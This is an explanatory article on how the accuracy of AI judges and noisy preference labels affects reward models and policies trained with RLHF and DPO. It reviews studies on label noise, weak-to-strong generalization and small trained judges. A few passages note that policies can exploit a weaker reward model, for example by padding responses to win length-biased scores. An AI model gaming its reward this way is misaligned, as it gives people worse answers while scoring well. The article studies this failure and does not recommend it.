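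The XS reward model was more accurate than the labels it was trained on. One likely reason is that a reward model scores one summary at a time, so it can't learn position bias. Errors caused by position act as random noise in its training data, and this noise partly cancels out over tens of thousands of pairs.

The soft labels probably helped as well. Where XS followed position, its averaged label would often have been close to 0.5. The loss pushes the score gap d in proportion to p − σ(d), where p is the label. When the two scores are equal, a label of 0.95 pushes them apart more than 20 times as hard as a label of 0.52. Label accuracy counts both labels equally, so it may have made XS look less useful than it was. If XS gave stable answers on 44% of the 92,000 pairs, the reward model still had about 40,000 stable labels to learn from.

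With L as the judge, the reward model was less accurate than the labels it was trained on. The reward model's small size can't be the whole explanation, because reward models of the same size did better when trained on human labels (79.3%) or on L's labels from the one-line prompt (77.9%). If the one-line run replaces the main one, the gap between L and XS falls only from 13.4 points in the labels to 11.5 in the reward models. The halving of the gap in the table therefore depends heavily on which prompt L was given.

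The two kinds of accuracy were also measured on different pairs. Label accuracy was measured on pairs with confident human labels, while Lee and colleagues describe no such filter for the held-out pairs used to test the reward models. Noisier human labels shrink every measured gap in accuracy. If the confident labels were right 95% of the time and the held-out labels 83%, then by the formula for measured agreement, a gap of 15.3 points on the first set would appear as about 11 points on the second, even if the reward models had copied their judges perfectly.

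### From reward models to policies

People compared the policies by ranking their summaries of the same post, with no known true answer and no ties allowed. They preferred the XS-trained policy to the baseline 68% of the time and the L-trained policy 71% of the time. The difference isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.07).

This result also isn't evidence that the two judges are equally good. A p-value of 0.07 for a 3-point difference implies a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the data are consistent with anything from no advantage for L to an advantage of about 6 points. The researchers would have needed roughly 3,700 independent ratings of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point difference.

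To adjust for length, Lee and colleagues trained a logistic regression for each pair of policies to predict which summary people would prefer from the ratio of the two lengths. They then used it to predict the win rate for summaries of equal length. The adjustment matters because the L-trained policy's summaries averaged 164 characters and the baseline's 132. At equal lengths, the XS-trained and L-trained policies both had a predicted win rate of 59%. Lee and colleagues caution that the adjustment is only as good as the regression. It may also remove some real quality, since a longer summary can be better by covering more of the post.

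These figures vary between comparisons within the study. In a separate comparison, a policy trained with the same judge and prompt as the 71% policy beat the baseline only 67% of the time, although its length-adjusted win rate, 63%, was higher than the 71% policy's. Policies trained on human labels won 73% of the time in one comparison and 74% in another, but 61% and 67% after adjusting for length. These differences are at least as large as the one between XS and L. Lee and colleagues also report only one same-size policy trained through a reward model.

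One result is hard to reconcile with a simple link between label accuracy and policy quality. The policy trained on L's labels from the one-line prompt, which were 76.1% accurate, beat the baseline 63% of the time. XS's labels were more than 13 points less accurate, yet the policy trained on them won 68% of the time. After adjustment for length, both win rates were 59%. The two win rates may come from different rating sessions, so they don't show that XS's labels were better, only that win rate over the baseline is an imprecise way to compare judges.

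Comparing the XS-trained and L-trained policies directly would have been more sensitive, but the paper reports no such comparison. When L labeled with two different prompts, the resulting policies' win rates over the baseline differed by only 4 points, yet people preferred one policy to the other 59% to 41% in a direct comparison. People might likewise have had a clear preference between the XS-trained and L-trained policies, even though their win rates over the baseline differed by only 3 points.

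Even so, the two policies plausibly do really differ somewhat less than their reward models. Both policies started from the same model, and the same penalty kept them close to it. Training with either reward model may also have produced the easiest improvements, such as including more of the post, which would be enough to beat an untrained baseline. A more accurate reward model would then matter mainly for finer distinctions.

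The choice of the final policy may have helped XS too. For each run, Lee and colleagues took four versions saved during training that scored well with the reward model. An off-the-shelf language model compared these versions' summaries with the baseline's, and the researchers read about a dozen examples before choosing a version. They don't name the language model or give its size. If it was a stronger judge than XS, it could have improved the XS result by screening out a version that had learned to exploit the weaker reward model.

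In the study's comparisons with human labels, gaps in reward model accuracy also did not carry over to the policies. On helpful dialogue, the reward model trained on human labels was 76.0% accurate and the one trained on L's labels 67.8%, but their policies beat the baseline at similar rates, 64% and 63%. On harmless dialogue, the human-label reward model was again more accurate, at 72.1% against 69.7%, but people rated 88% of the AI-label policy's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the human-label policy and 64% for the baseline.

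One explanation for those gaps is that a reward model trained on human labels can learn the annotators' habits as well as what makes a response good, which gives it an advantage on test pairs labeled in the same way. The reward models trained on XS's and L's labels didn't have that advantage, so more of the 7.8-point gap between them may reflect real differences in judgment.

### XS as the direct source of reward

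Lee and colleagues also tried XS without a reward model. During reinforcement learning, the judge read each new summary and assigned a probability to every score from 1 to 10. The software multiplied each score by its probability, added the results and rescaled the total to lie between −1 and 1. A judge that split its probability evenly between 7 and 8 would give 7.5 before rescaling.

The resulting policy beat the baseline 74% of the time, or 65% after the length adjustment. People also preferred it to the policy whose reward model was trained on XS's labels 60% of the time. XS was the judge in both runs, so its ability to judge can't explain the difference. Lee and colleagues suggest that information is lost when a reward model is trained to imitate the judge. Scoring one summary at a time also avoids the choice between two positions, which had made so many of XS's labels unreliable. And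 the judge scores summaries that the policy is currently writing, while the reward model learned from pairs that other models wrote earlier.

With a reward model trained on L's labels, the win rate was 71%, so the small judge did at least as well when used directly. But L might also have gained from direct use, which Lee and colleagues didn't try because of the computing it would require. In the 2024 conference version, Lee and colleagues report that AI feedback can improve a policy even when the judge is the same model as the policy before training. Later experiments use judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to supply rewards directly.

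### Paying for a large judge once

Because the judge labels the pairs only once, Lee and colleagues think a team could afford a judge even larger than L, which might produce better labels. Their estimate of about 6 cents a pair is for GPT-4, although PaLM 2 did the labeling in their experiments. An average prompt had 830 tokens, at 3 cents per thousand, and the judge's reasoning added 61 tokens, at 6 cents per thousand. The total is 2.9 cents for one order of the two responses and 5.7 cents for both orders. The prompt accounts for almost 90% of the cost, so leaving out the written reasoning would have saved little. Labeling each pair in only one order would have halved the cost. The estimate of 67 cents for human labeling assumes that an annotator reads 304 words at about 11 cents per 50 words, and it leaves out training and management.

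At those prices, labeling all 92,000 pairs with the larger judge would cost about $5,300, so a cheaper judge could have saved at most that much. Whether the saving is worth losing 15 points of label accuracy depends on how much that loss affects the policy, which is uncertain from Google's data. A team that can't tell has a reason to pay for the larger judge when the cost is small compared with the rest of its training budget.

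The argument is weaker when labeling happens more than once. Some teams have the partly trained policy write new pairs and label those too, so they pay for labeling again in every round. Direct scoring costs even more. Google's policy trained for eight passes over roughly 117,000 posts. At one summary per post in each pass, the judge would have to score more than 900,000 summaries, compared with 184,000 calls to label every pair in both orders. Each new training run would also need its own scoring, whereas a team can reuse stored labels.

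## How much label error a reward model tolerates

Google's smallest PaLM 2 judge was 15 points less accurate than the largest, yet the policies trained using their labels beat the baseline about equally often. The effect of such a gap depends on the kind of mistakes as well as their number. Random mistakes largely cancel out over many thousands of pairs, but a reward model can learn mistakes that follow a pattern.

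### Random errors and the value of a label

Suppose an ideal labeler would prefer response A to response B with probability p, and a judge reproduces the ideal labeler's choice with probability a, whatever the responses contain. The judge's label favors A if the ideal choice is A and the judge gets it right, or if the ideal choice is B and the judge gets it wrong. The probability of a label for A is therefore

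ap + (1 − a)(1 − p) = (2a − 1)p + (1 − a)

Subtracting one half shows what the errors do:

observed preference − ½ = (2a − 1)(p − ½)

If a judge's errors are random and its accuracy is a, they multiply every preference's distance from 50% by the same factor, 2a − 1. The factor is positive whenever a exceeds one half, so the preferred response stays the same. With enough pairs, a reward model could in principle learn the correct ranking from a judge that is right only 55% of the time. *ROPO* (2024) derives the same relation for the preferences a policy learns through DPO.

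Random errors increase the number of labels needed for training. When a preference is close, the share of n labels that favor A has a standard error of about 1/(2√n). If errors halve the preference's distance from 50%, the standard error must halve too, which takes four times as many labels. The number needed grows roughly as 1/(2a − 1)², where a is the judge's accuracy. The table applies this to the accuracies of Google's three judges, using a true preference of 0.9 as an example.

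| Label accuracy | Observed preference | Score gap the reward model learns | Labels needed per perfect label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 2.2 | 1 |
| 78.0% | 0.72 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 73.8% | 0.69 | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| 62.7% | 0.60 | 0.4 | 15.5 |

The ratio between two entries in the last column shows how many labels from one judge are worth one label from another. One label at 78.0% accuracy is worth about 4.9 labels at 62.7%, but only about 1.4 at 73.8%. The last column assumes that the two responses being compared are almost equally preferred. Where an ideal labeler would almost always choose the same response, the ratios rise to about 6.6 and 1.6.

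On these figures, the least accurate judge is the better buy only if its labels cost less than about a fifth as much as the most accurate judge's. The middle judge's labels need to be only about 28% cheaper. The extra labels must come from new pairs, because a judge asked again about the same pair will mostly repeat its mistakes. A team would therefore have to pay for writing the responses in those pairs as well as for judging them.

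The exchange rate holds only when errors are random and the reference labels are accurate. Independent mistakes in the reference labels have little effect on it, because they shrink 2a − 1 by the same factor for both judges and that factor cancels in the ratio. Mistakes that a judge shares with the human annotators don't cancel, so they make its labels look more valuable than they are.

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves a related result for a version of DPO that corrects its loss for a known rate of random flips. With n labels, its bound on how far the policy falls short of the best one grows as 1/(2a − 1) and shrinks as 1/√n. Keeping the bound constant takes 1/(2a − 1)² times as many labels as it would with no flips, the same rate as above. The theorem covers the corrected loss, not an ordinary reward model, and the bound describes the worst case. In the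 paper's experiments, ordinary DPO did significantly worse when the flip rate was high.

### Why losing labels may cost little

If random errors act like a smaller dataset, their cost depends on how much the missing labels would have helped, and the benefit of extra preference data falls off quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured this with a gold evaluator, a 70-billion-parameter reward model whose scores stood in for true quality. It labeled up to 300,000 pairs, which they used to train reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They then optimized against each of these and checked the results with the gold evaluator. The improvement in true quality grew roughly as

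√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far the policy may move from its starting point, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The logarithm makes the loss from random errors small. At an exchange rate of 4.9, 92,000 labels from the weaker judge are worth about 19,000 from the stronger one. Putting both label counts into the formula, with K large enough not to matter, gives a loss of about 7% of the achievable improvement. This figure is rough because it omits a constant inside the logarithm that reflects how well labels on one prompt carry over to others. If they carry over poorly, the loss is larger.

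The same law held when Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels. They drew the noise from the Bradley–Terry model, which puts most mistakes on pairs of nearly equal quality. Real judges also make most of their mistakes on such pairs, so this test is more realistic than flipping labels uniformly.

Random error alone doesn't seem to explain the accuracy gap between Google's reward models, however. In OpenAI's earlier work on the same Reddit summaries, doubling the number of labels raised reward model accuracy by about 1.1 points. A factor of 4.9 is about 2.3 doublings, so purely random errors should have lowered the accuracy of the smallest judge's reward model by about 2.5 points, but the measured gap was 7.8 points. The smallest judge may have done especially badly on difficult pairs, which Google's test of label accuracy left out, or some of its mistakes may have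 followed a pattern. The calculation is too rough to show which.

### Experiments that swapped labels on purpose

Several teams have tested reward models' tolerance by corrupting a known share of human or other reference labels. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels at random in four public preference datasets and trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. These figures understate the loss, because random guessing already scores 50%. For example, a model that falls from 70% to 63% keeps 90% of its accuracy but loses about a third of its advantage over guessing.

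The reward models mostly became less confident, with predicted preferences moving towards 50%, as the formula implies. On one dataset this even improved calibration. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when 30% of labels were flipped.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports similar tolerance for an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Its score on the RewardBench test was 0.843 with the original labels, 0.804 with 25% of labels randomized and 0.757 with 50% randomized. A randomized label is still right about half the time, so randomizing 50% of the labels made only about a quarter of them wrong. Randomizing every label lowered the score to 0.532, close to chance. Scores fell least on safety questions and most on difficult chat and reasoning questions.

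Wu (2026) ran a more detailed experiment in *Aligning to Illusions*, a study prompted by the finding that people often fail to notice when someone has switched their choice. Fifty annotators missed 91% of 200 such switches. To test how mislabeled pairs affect training, Wu swapped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels in Anthropic's set of 160,800 human-labeled pairs. At each rate, Wu trained an 86-million-parameter reward model and a 2-billion-parameter one several times each.

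The detailed results, apparently for the smaller model, are as follows.

| Labels swapped | Fall in pairwise accuracy | Test pairs ranked differently from the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 20% | 2.5 points | not given |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

A team that checked only accuracy would hardly notice a 10% swap. Errors in the test labels make the measured losses smaller than the true ones. A rough estimate, based on how often Anthropic's researchers agreed with crowdworkers, is that about 75% of its human labels are right. If so, each point of true accuracy lost lowers measured accuracy by only half a point, and the first three losses are really about 2, 5 and 9 points. The training labels also had errors before Wu swapped any. If they were 75% accurate, swapping 30% of them left them 60% accurate, slightly below the measured figure for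 Google's smallest judge.

Reward margins, the average score gaps in favor of the human-preferred response, shrank much faster than accuracy. The 86-million-parameter model lost half its margin with 16.3% of labels swapped, and the 2-billion-parameter model with 32.6%. The formula predicts that half the gap disappears at a swap rate of 25% for close preferences, or about 19% for a true preference of 0.9. The larger model tolerated more swapped labels than that before losing half its margin. Wu suggests that greater capacity makes a reward model more robust, but two models of different designs are weak evidence for a trend.

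Smaller margins can be harmless. If all scores shrink by half, best-of-N sampling still picks the same response. In reinforcement learning, halving the scores has the same effect as doubling the penalty coefficient β, which a team can undo by halving β. The changed rankings in the table do more harm because rescaling the scores can't restore the original order.

As the labels lost information, the reward model's scores became more correlated with response length. The correlation rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.22 with 10% of labels swapped and 0.29 with 30%. At 50%, where the labels contained no information, it returned to 0.15, but a rank correlation was 0.39. (Wu's main text compares this 0.39 with the 0.16 for clean labels, although they are different statistics.) So even a reward model trained on noise scores responses by some surface feature rather than at random, and a policy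 trained against it would probably learn to write longer responses.

Wu also tested how the swaps affected best-of-N sampling. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, a corrupted reward model selected the response it scored highest, and the clean reward model graded that response. Selecting with the clean model raised the grade by 0.335, and this gain fell to about zero as swaps reached 50%. Every reward model's own scores kept rising as it had more responses to choose from, even when the model was trained on pure noise, so those scores did not reveal the decline. Because the clean model was trained on the same human labels, the test measures departure from that model more than loss of true quality.

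The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the smaller reward model ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the one trained on clean labels. Reversing the 30% with the largest margins changed the ranking of 23%, about the same as reversing a random 30%. AI judges make most of their mistakes on close pairs, but Wu's test was harsher than an unbiased judge's errors would be, because it made all of those labels wrong and an unbiased judge gets at least half of them right. Aouad and colleagues' noise also fell mostly on close pairs, but it didn't reverse the typical label, and their law still held.

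### Errors that a reward model can learn

Two judges that are both right on 80% of pairs can produce reward models of different accuracy. If a judge makes its mistakes at random, a reward model trained on enough of its labels can approach 100% accuracy. If the judge instead always picks the longer response, and that response is the better one 80% of the time, the reward model learns to measure length and stays at 80%, however many pairs the judge labels. Its accuracy may be much lower once a policy has learned to pad its responses.

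The Bradley–Terry model shows why more data doesn't help. Suppose a judge's log-odds for A are the true score gap plus a bonus b for every extra word:

log-odds of choosing A = r(A) − r(B) + b(length of A − length of B)

A reward model that gives each response the score r + b × length fits these labels perfectly. Training therefore teaches the model the bias, and more labels only make its estimate of b more precise. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the same argument about human annotators whose condition, such as tiredness, shifts their choices in a consistent direction.

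To check whether a judge's mistakes are systematic, a team can train reward models on a quarter, half and all of the judge's labels, then test each model on a few hundred reliable human labels. If accuracy is still rising, more labels from the same judge should help. If it has leveled off well below the accuracy of a reward model trained on human labels, the remaining mistakes are probably systematic, and a better judge would help more than a larger dataset.

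*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI study, directly compares the two kinds of error. Its main purpose was to find out whether people could one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, using small models in place of people. In one experiment, the task was to decide whether answers to science questions were correct. The weak supervisor was a simple classifier that used only some of a language model's internal features. The student used all of them, so it could copy the supervisor exactly.

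The student trained on the supervisor's labels was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When Burns and colleagues instead trained it on true labels, with enough flipped at random to match the supervisor's accuracy, the student became much more accurate than its labels. They also added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. That student was about as accurate as the supervisor's original labels, because training had removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

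They also wrote the weak label into the question itself on other language tasks, which made copying trivial. The student then performed barely better than its supervisor. These tasks had right and wrong answers rather than pairs of responses to compare, so the results illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how large the effect is in reward models.

### Weak labels for a stronger reward model

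Burns and colleagues also ran their main experiment on reward models. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student accuracy − weak accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − weak accuracy)

The weak accuracy is the accuracy of the small model that supplies the labels. The student is a larger model trained on those labels, and the ceiling is the accuracy of the same larger model trained on true labels. Suppose, for example, that the small model is right on 64% of test pairs and the larger model reaches 74% after training on human labels. If the larger model reaches 65% after training on the small model's labels, it has recovered (65 − 64) / (74 − 64), or 10%, of the gap. If it reached only 64%, it would have recovered 0%.

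The models were pretrained versions of GPT-4 at many sizes, and the data were human comparisons used to train reward models for ChatGPT. Each small model was trained on half of the comparisons and then gave soft labels to the other half. Students trained on these labels usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the two models were fairly close in size. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. Noise in the human test labels can't easily explain the poor result on comparisons, because independent mistakes shrink the numerator and denominator of the recovered fraction by the same factor.

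Part of the explanation is that the students copied their supervisors' mistakes. A student's loss falls whenever it predicts the weak label, even if that label is wrong, and with unlimited data it would reproduce its supervisor's choices exactly. The student is protected because it sees limited data and already has some grasp of what makes a response good. It may therefore learn to tell good responses from bad ones more easily than it learns a smaller model's peculiar errors. But if those errors follow a simple rule, such as favoring length or confident wording, the student can learn the rule just as easily.

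The results fit this account. Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some errors. When students were much larger than their supervisors, their accuracy on human labels rose and then fell within a single pass over the data. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, which suggests that using a capable reward model can partly protect against a weak judge's errors.

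Two changes together raised the share of the gap recovered to 30–40%. Stopping training when accuracy on human labels was highest added about 5 percentage points, though a team without such labels couldn't do this. Training the student first to predict the text of the responses, without preference labels, added 10 to 20 points. Burns and colleagues left open why reward modeling was so much harder than the language tasks. According to a later experiment with a 125-million-parameter judge, weak labels can even match human ones.

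### Weak-to-strong reward models in 2026

More recent open models recovered much more of the gap. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, May 2026) repeated the experiment with six public preference datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. A 1-billion-parameter Llama labeled data for an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 did the same for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. As in the OpenAI study, the small model learned from the original labels on half of the data, then gave soft labels to the other half. The table shows accuracy on unseen pairs from the same dataset, averaged over three runs.

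| Dataset | Llama: weak / student / ceiling | Qwen3: weak / student / ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.0 / 75.7 / 79.3 | 75.7 / 72.7 / 79.2 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 69.5 / 72.6 / 72.6 | 71.1 / 71.5 / 71.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 74.9 / 76.7 / 77.3 | 77.0 / 76.6 / 77.4 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 70.0 / 73.1 / 72.5 | 71.8 / 73.3 / 72.7 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 85.9 / 90.8 / 89.3 | 88.0 / 88.8 / 88.1 |
| RAIL | 89.2 / 90.2 / 91.1 | 89.3 / 88.8 / 92.0 |

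The student beat its supervisor in 9 of the 12 cases. The share of the gap recovered is almost meaningless for individual cases, because the ceiling is often barely above the supervisor. For Qwen3 on PKU-SafeRLHF, the share is over 1,000%. On average, the ceiling was 2.2 points above the supervisors and the students were 1.2 points above them, so the students recovered a little over half of the gap.

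This is far more than the 10% in OpenAI's study, and the two studies differ in too many ways to say why. One possible reason is that Le and colleagues started from models already tuned to follow instructions, which may have helped in the same way as OpenAI's extra training on response text. Their larger models were also only about five and eight times the size of the smaller ones.

Le and colleagues focused mainly on unfamiliar data, testing each reward model on the other two datasets in its category, which had different prompts, response styles and labeling rules. On average, the students scored 6.4 points below a model of the same size trained on the test dataset's own labels. Most of that gap came from the change of dataset. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on original labels from a different dataset already scored 5.2 points lower, and replacing those labels with weak ones lowered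 the score by another 1.15 points.

Some results were worse than the average. A Llama student trained on weak labels for HelpSteer3 scored 54.4% on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, compared with 61.0% for the model trained on the original labels. But the students beat their small supervisors in 22 of the 24 tests on unfamiliar datasets, by 2.4 points on average. These results suggest that a team with a limited budget can gain more from collecting pairs similar to those its reward model will score than from replacing a small, trained judge's labels with original ones.

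Le and colleagues suspected that students lose general knowledge when they fit one dataset's weak labels too closely. They added a penalty for moving the student's internal representations away from those of the original model. This reduced the extra harm from weak labels on unfamiliar datasets from 1.15 points to 0.23 and lengthened training by about 14%. In a best-of-4 test on UltraFeedback, the reward model also picked the top response 2.2 points more often with the penalty. However, Qwen3 trained on HelpSteer3 still did worse than its supervisor on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs.

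The small models in both studies had learned to judge from thousands of labeled pairs. A small model that is only prompted may have stronger biases, such as the position bias of Google's smallest judge. Some of the "original" labels weren't human, because UltraFeedback's came from GPT-4. On that dataset, the experiment measures how well a small model passes on a larger judge's preferences.

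## A 125-million-parameter judge compared with GPT-4

The best evidence that judge size hardly matters comes from small models trained on human preferences before labeling. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) compared judges ranging from OPT-125M, a 125-million-parameter model from 2022, to GPT-4. The policy trained on OPT-125M's labels scored slightly higher than the one trained on GPT-4's. Tao and Li trained the policies directly on the labels with DPO, so the experiment produced no separate reward model.

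### How the small judge labels a pair

Tao and Li started with about 100,000 of Anthropic's human-labeled pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness. They kept the human labels on half of the pairs and hid them on the other half, then proceeded as follows:

1. They fine-tuned the small model on the human-preferred responses in the labeled half, so that it learned to write replies of that kind (supervised fine-tuning).
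2. They trained it further with DPO on the labeled pairs.
3. They used it as the judge to label the other half.
4. They fine-tuned a second model, the policy, on the responses the judge preferred, then trained it with DPO on the judge's labels.

In step 3, nobody asks the judge which response is better. The software instead computes how much DPO training changed the probability of each response:

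r(response) = β log(probability after DPO / probability before DPO)

This is DPO's implicit reward, and the response with the higher value gets the "preferred" label. Suppose DPO made response A three times as likely as before and response B half as likely. With β at 0.1, as in this experiment, A scores 0.11 and B scores −0.07, so A is labeled "preferred". The software scores each response separately, so there is no position bias.

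For comparison, Tao and Li repeated step 4 on another copy of the policy, using the human labels for the same pairs. A 7-billion-parameter reward model then served as the gold evaluator, scoring the policies' responses to test prompts.

### Similar policies from very different judges

The table gives the results for a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, which scored about 2.2 before any training.

| Source of labels | Preparation | Policy's gold reward |
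|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | | 4.63 |
| OPT-125M | Trained on human labels | 4.84 |
| OPT-1.3B | Trained on human labels | 4.78 |
| Llama-3-8B | Trained on human labels | 4.91 |
| GPT-4 | Prompt only | 4.52 |

Among the trained judges, a 64-fold increase in size raised the policy's score by only 0.07. For all seven policies with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, OPT-125M's labels led to a higher gold reward than human labels did, for example 6.91 against 6.69 for OPT-13B. The same was true of four policies trained to summarize Reddit posts. When GPT-4 compared the dialogue policies on 100 prompts each, it rated those trained with OPT-125M's labels about equal to those trained with human labels.

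These scores are too noisy to rank the judges. Tao and Li repeated the main comparison with five other random splits of the data and got averages of 4.81 for OPT-125M's labels and 4.67 for human labels. They report variances of 0.12 and 0.14, which imply that scores typically varied by about 0.35 between runs. With that much variation, OPT-125M's lead of 0.32 over GPT-4 could easily be chance. Even if the reported figures are actually standard deviations, the lead would be less than two standard errors.

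Two other small judges, GPT-Neo-125M and Pythia-160M, gave 4.55 and 4.87. Switching between models of almost the same size therefore made more difference than going from 125 million to 8 billion parameters. The experiment is good evidence that size doesn't have a large effect among trained judges, but weak evidence that OPT-125M judges better than GPT-4.

### Why labels that often contradicted people worked

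OPT-125M's labels matched human labels on only 60.6% of pairs, slightly below the 62.7% that Google's smallest judge achieved on summaries. Tao and Li argue that this figure understates the judge's quality, because the human labels contain many errors and the judge errs mostly on pairs whose responses are close in quality.

There is good evidence that the human labels are noisy. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than a quarter of Anthropic's labels had little or no support from a committee of reward models. Screening labelers doesn't remove the noise. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that contractors who had passed a screening test agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If about 75% of Anthropic's labels are right, as the agreement between its researchers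 and crowdworkers suggests, OPT-125M's measured accuracy of 60.6% corresponds to a true accuracy of about 71%. This estimate is too high if the model learned the crowdworkers' biases from their labels.

The gold evaluator's scores support the claim about close pairs. Where OPT-125M and people agreed, the preferred response scored 2.27 points higher than the rejected one. Where they disagreed, the judge's choice scored 0.36 points lower on average, and it scored higher 44.3% of the time. Tao and Li also asked GPT-4 to judge 100 pairs of both kinds, ten times each. GPT-4 gave its more common answer 84% of the time on the agreed pairs and 66% on the disputed ones. Guessing at random ten times would give about 62%, so GPT-4 was close to guessing on the disputed pairs.

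By the gold evaluator's standard, the two sets of labels differed little in quality. They disagreed on 39.4% of pairs, and the evaluator agreed with the human label on 55.7% of those. Across all pairs, human labels therefore matched the evaluator's preference only about 4.5 percentage points more often than the judge's labels did. The average score gap between preferred and rejected responses was 1.52 with human labels and 1.23 with the judge's. Flipping 39.4% of the human labels at random would have reduced the gap to about 0.32.

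Tao and Li tested that difference by reversing 39.4% of the human labels at random. These labels matched the originals as often as OPT-125M's did, but the policy trained on them scored 3.91 instead of 4.84.

Because people's choices are so noisy, Tao and Li distrust accuracy on human test labels as a measure, and they question OpenAI's contrary finding that reward models trained on weak labels fell well short of those trained on human labels. But the gold evaluator they use instead is itself a reward model and may share some of the judge's preferences. In one example, a user asks which vegetables offer the most health benefits. OPT-125M preferred a reply that listed kale, broccoli and others, while the crowdworker preferred a reply that asked what the user meant. The evaluator gave the list 6.82 and the question 3.25. The list may well be better, but if both models generally prefer direct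 answers, that would raise both the judge's apparent quality and the policy's score.

### Training only on contradicted labels

In another test, Tao and Li trained the policy only on the OPT-125M labels that contradicted the human labels. The policy's gold reward still rose by 1.79 from its untrained level, compared with 2.61 when it trained on all of the judge's labels.

The policy could improve even if most of the contradicted labels were wrong, because the recipe first fine-tunes it on the preferred responses, before DPO compares them with the rejected ones. An untrained OPT model only continues text, so imitating almost any sensible reply should make it a better assistant. Even the responses that people rejected averaged a gold reward of 4.23, well above the untrained policy's 2.2.

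When Tao and Li skipped fine-tuning, the gain from OPT-125M's full set of labels fell from 2.61 to 1.61, and the gain from human labels fell from 2.41 to 1.55. They don't report the gain from fine-tuning alone on the contradicted pairs, but much of the 1.79 gain may have had little to do with whether the labels were correct.

Fine-tuning doesn't always help, though. When Tao and Li reversed the human labels on a random 39.4% of pairs and trained only on those pairs, the policy scored 0.69 points lower than before training. DPO was pushing it away from responses that were often clearly better. The two responses were closer in quality on the pairs where OPT-125M had contradicted people, so the wrong labels did less damage there.

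The next table compares all these runs. The averages for randomly selected pairs are estimates that assume the samples resembled the full set.

| Training labels | Match human labels | Average gold reward of preferred responses | Gap over rejected responses | Policy's gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, random 39.4% of pairs, all reversed | 0% | 4.2 | −1.5 | 1.53 |
| Human, all pairs, 39.4% reversed at random | 60.6% | 5.2 | 0.3 | 3.91 |
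| OPT-125M, only where it contradicted people | 0% | 5.2 | −0.4 | 4.01 |
| Human, random 60.6% of pairs | 100% | 5.8 | 1.5 | 4.57 |
| Human, all pairs | 100% | 5.8 | 1.5 | 4.63 |
| OPT-125M, only where it matched people | 100% | 5.9 | 2.3 | 4.78 |
| OPT-125M, all pairs | 60.6% | 5.6 | 1.2 | 4.84 |

The policy's score follows the quality of the preferred responses much more closely than the labels' agreement with human labels. The two runs whose preferred responses averaged 5.2 produced nearly the same policy, although one set of labels matched human labels 60.6% of the time and the other never did. Seven single runs with different numbers of pairs can't establish this pattern, but research on DPO also suggests it.

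Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the policy that minimizes the DPO loss when preferred and rejected responses come from two separate distributions:

π(y) ∝ (π_preferred(y) / π_rejected(y))^(1/β) × π_start(y)

DPO raises the probability of responses that are more common among the preferred responses than among the rejected ones. It can do little to raise the probability of excellent responses that are missing from the data. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, raising the quality of the preferred responses consistently improved the policy, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. If this is right, a judge's mistake on a close pair does little harm, because the response it prefers is almost as good as the other. OPT-125M's preferred responses averaged 5.63, compared with 5.77 for those chosen by people.

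Contradicted labels might do more harm to a reward model. It doesn't learn to write responses, so it can't benefit from imitating good ones. It learns only from the contrast between the two responses in each pair. A reward model trained only on contradicted labels would probably rank many human-labeled pairs the wrong way round. Tao and Li's result therefore shows that a small judge's labels can train a good policy through DPO, but not how well the same labels would train a reward model.

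### A trained judge against a prompted one

The comparison with GPT-4 mixes the effect of size with that of training. OPT-125M was trained on about 50,000 human choices on the same kind of conversation, while GPT-4 had only a prompt based on Google's. Tao and Li rightly conclude that a small model trained for the task can do better than a much larger one that relies on prompting. They did not train GPT-4 on the human labels, so the experiment can't show whether OPT-125M would match it if both had the same training.

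The small judge needed fewer labels than the main experiment gave it. With a sixteenth of the pairs labeled, or about 6,000, the resulting policy scored 4.31, against 4.37 for the policy trained on human labels for the remaining pairs. With an eighth, the scores were 4.72 and 4.74. (The human-label score later fell to 4.63 as the split changed, another sign of how much these figures vary.)

At Google's 2023 estimate of 67 cents per human label, those 12,500 labels would cost about $8,400, while GPT-4 could label all 100,000 pairs for about $6,000. Both estimates come from summaries rather than dialogue, but they suggest that a small trained judge isn't necessarily cheaper. It makes most sense when a team already has suitable human labels or expects to use the judge on many more pairs.

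### Giving confident labels more weight

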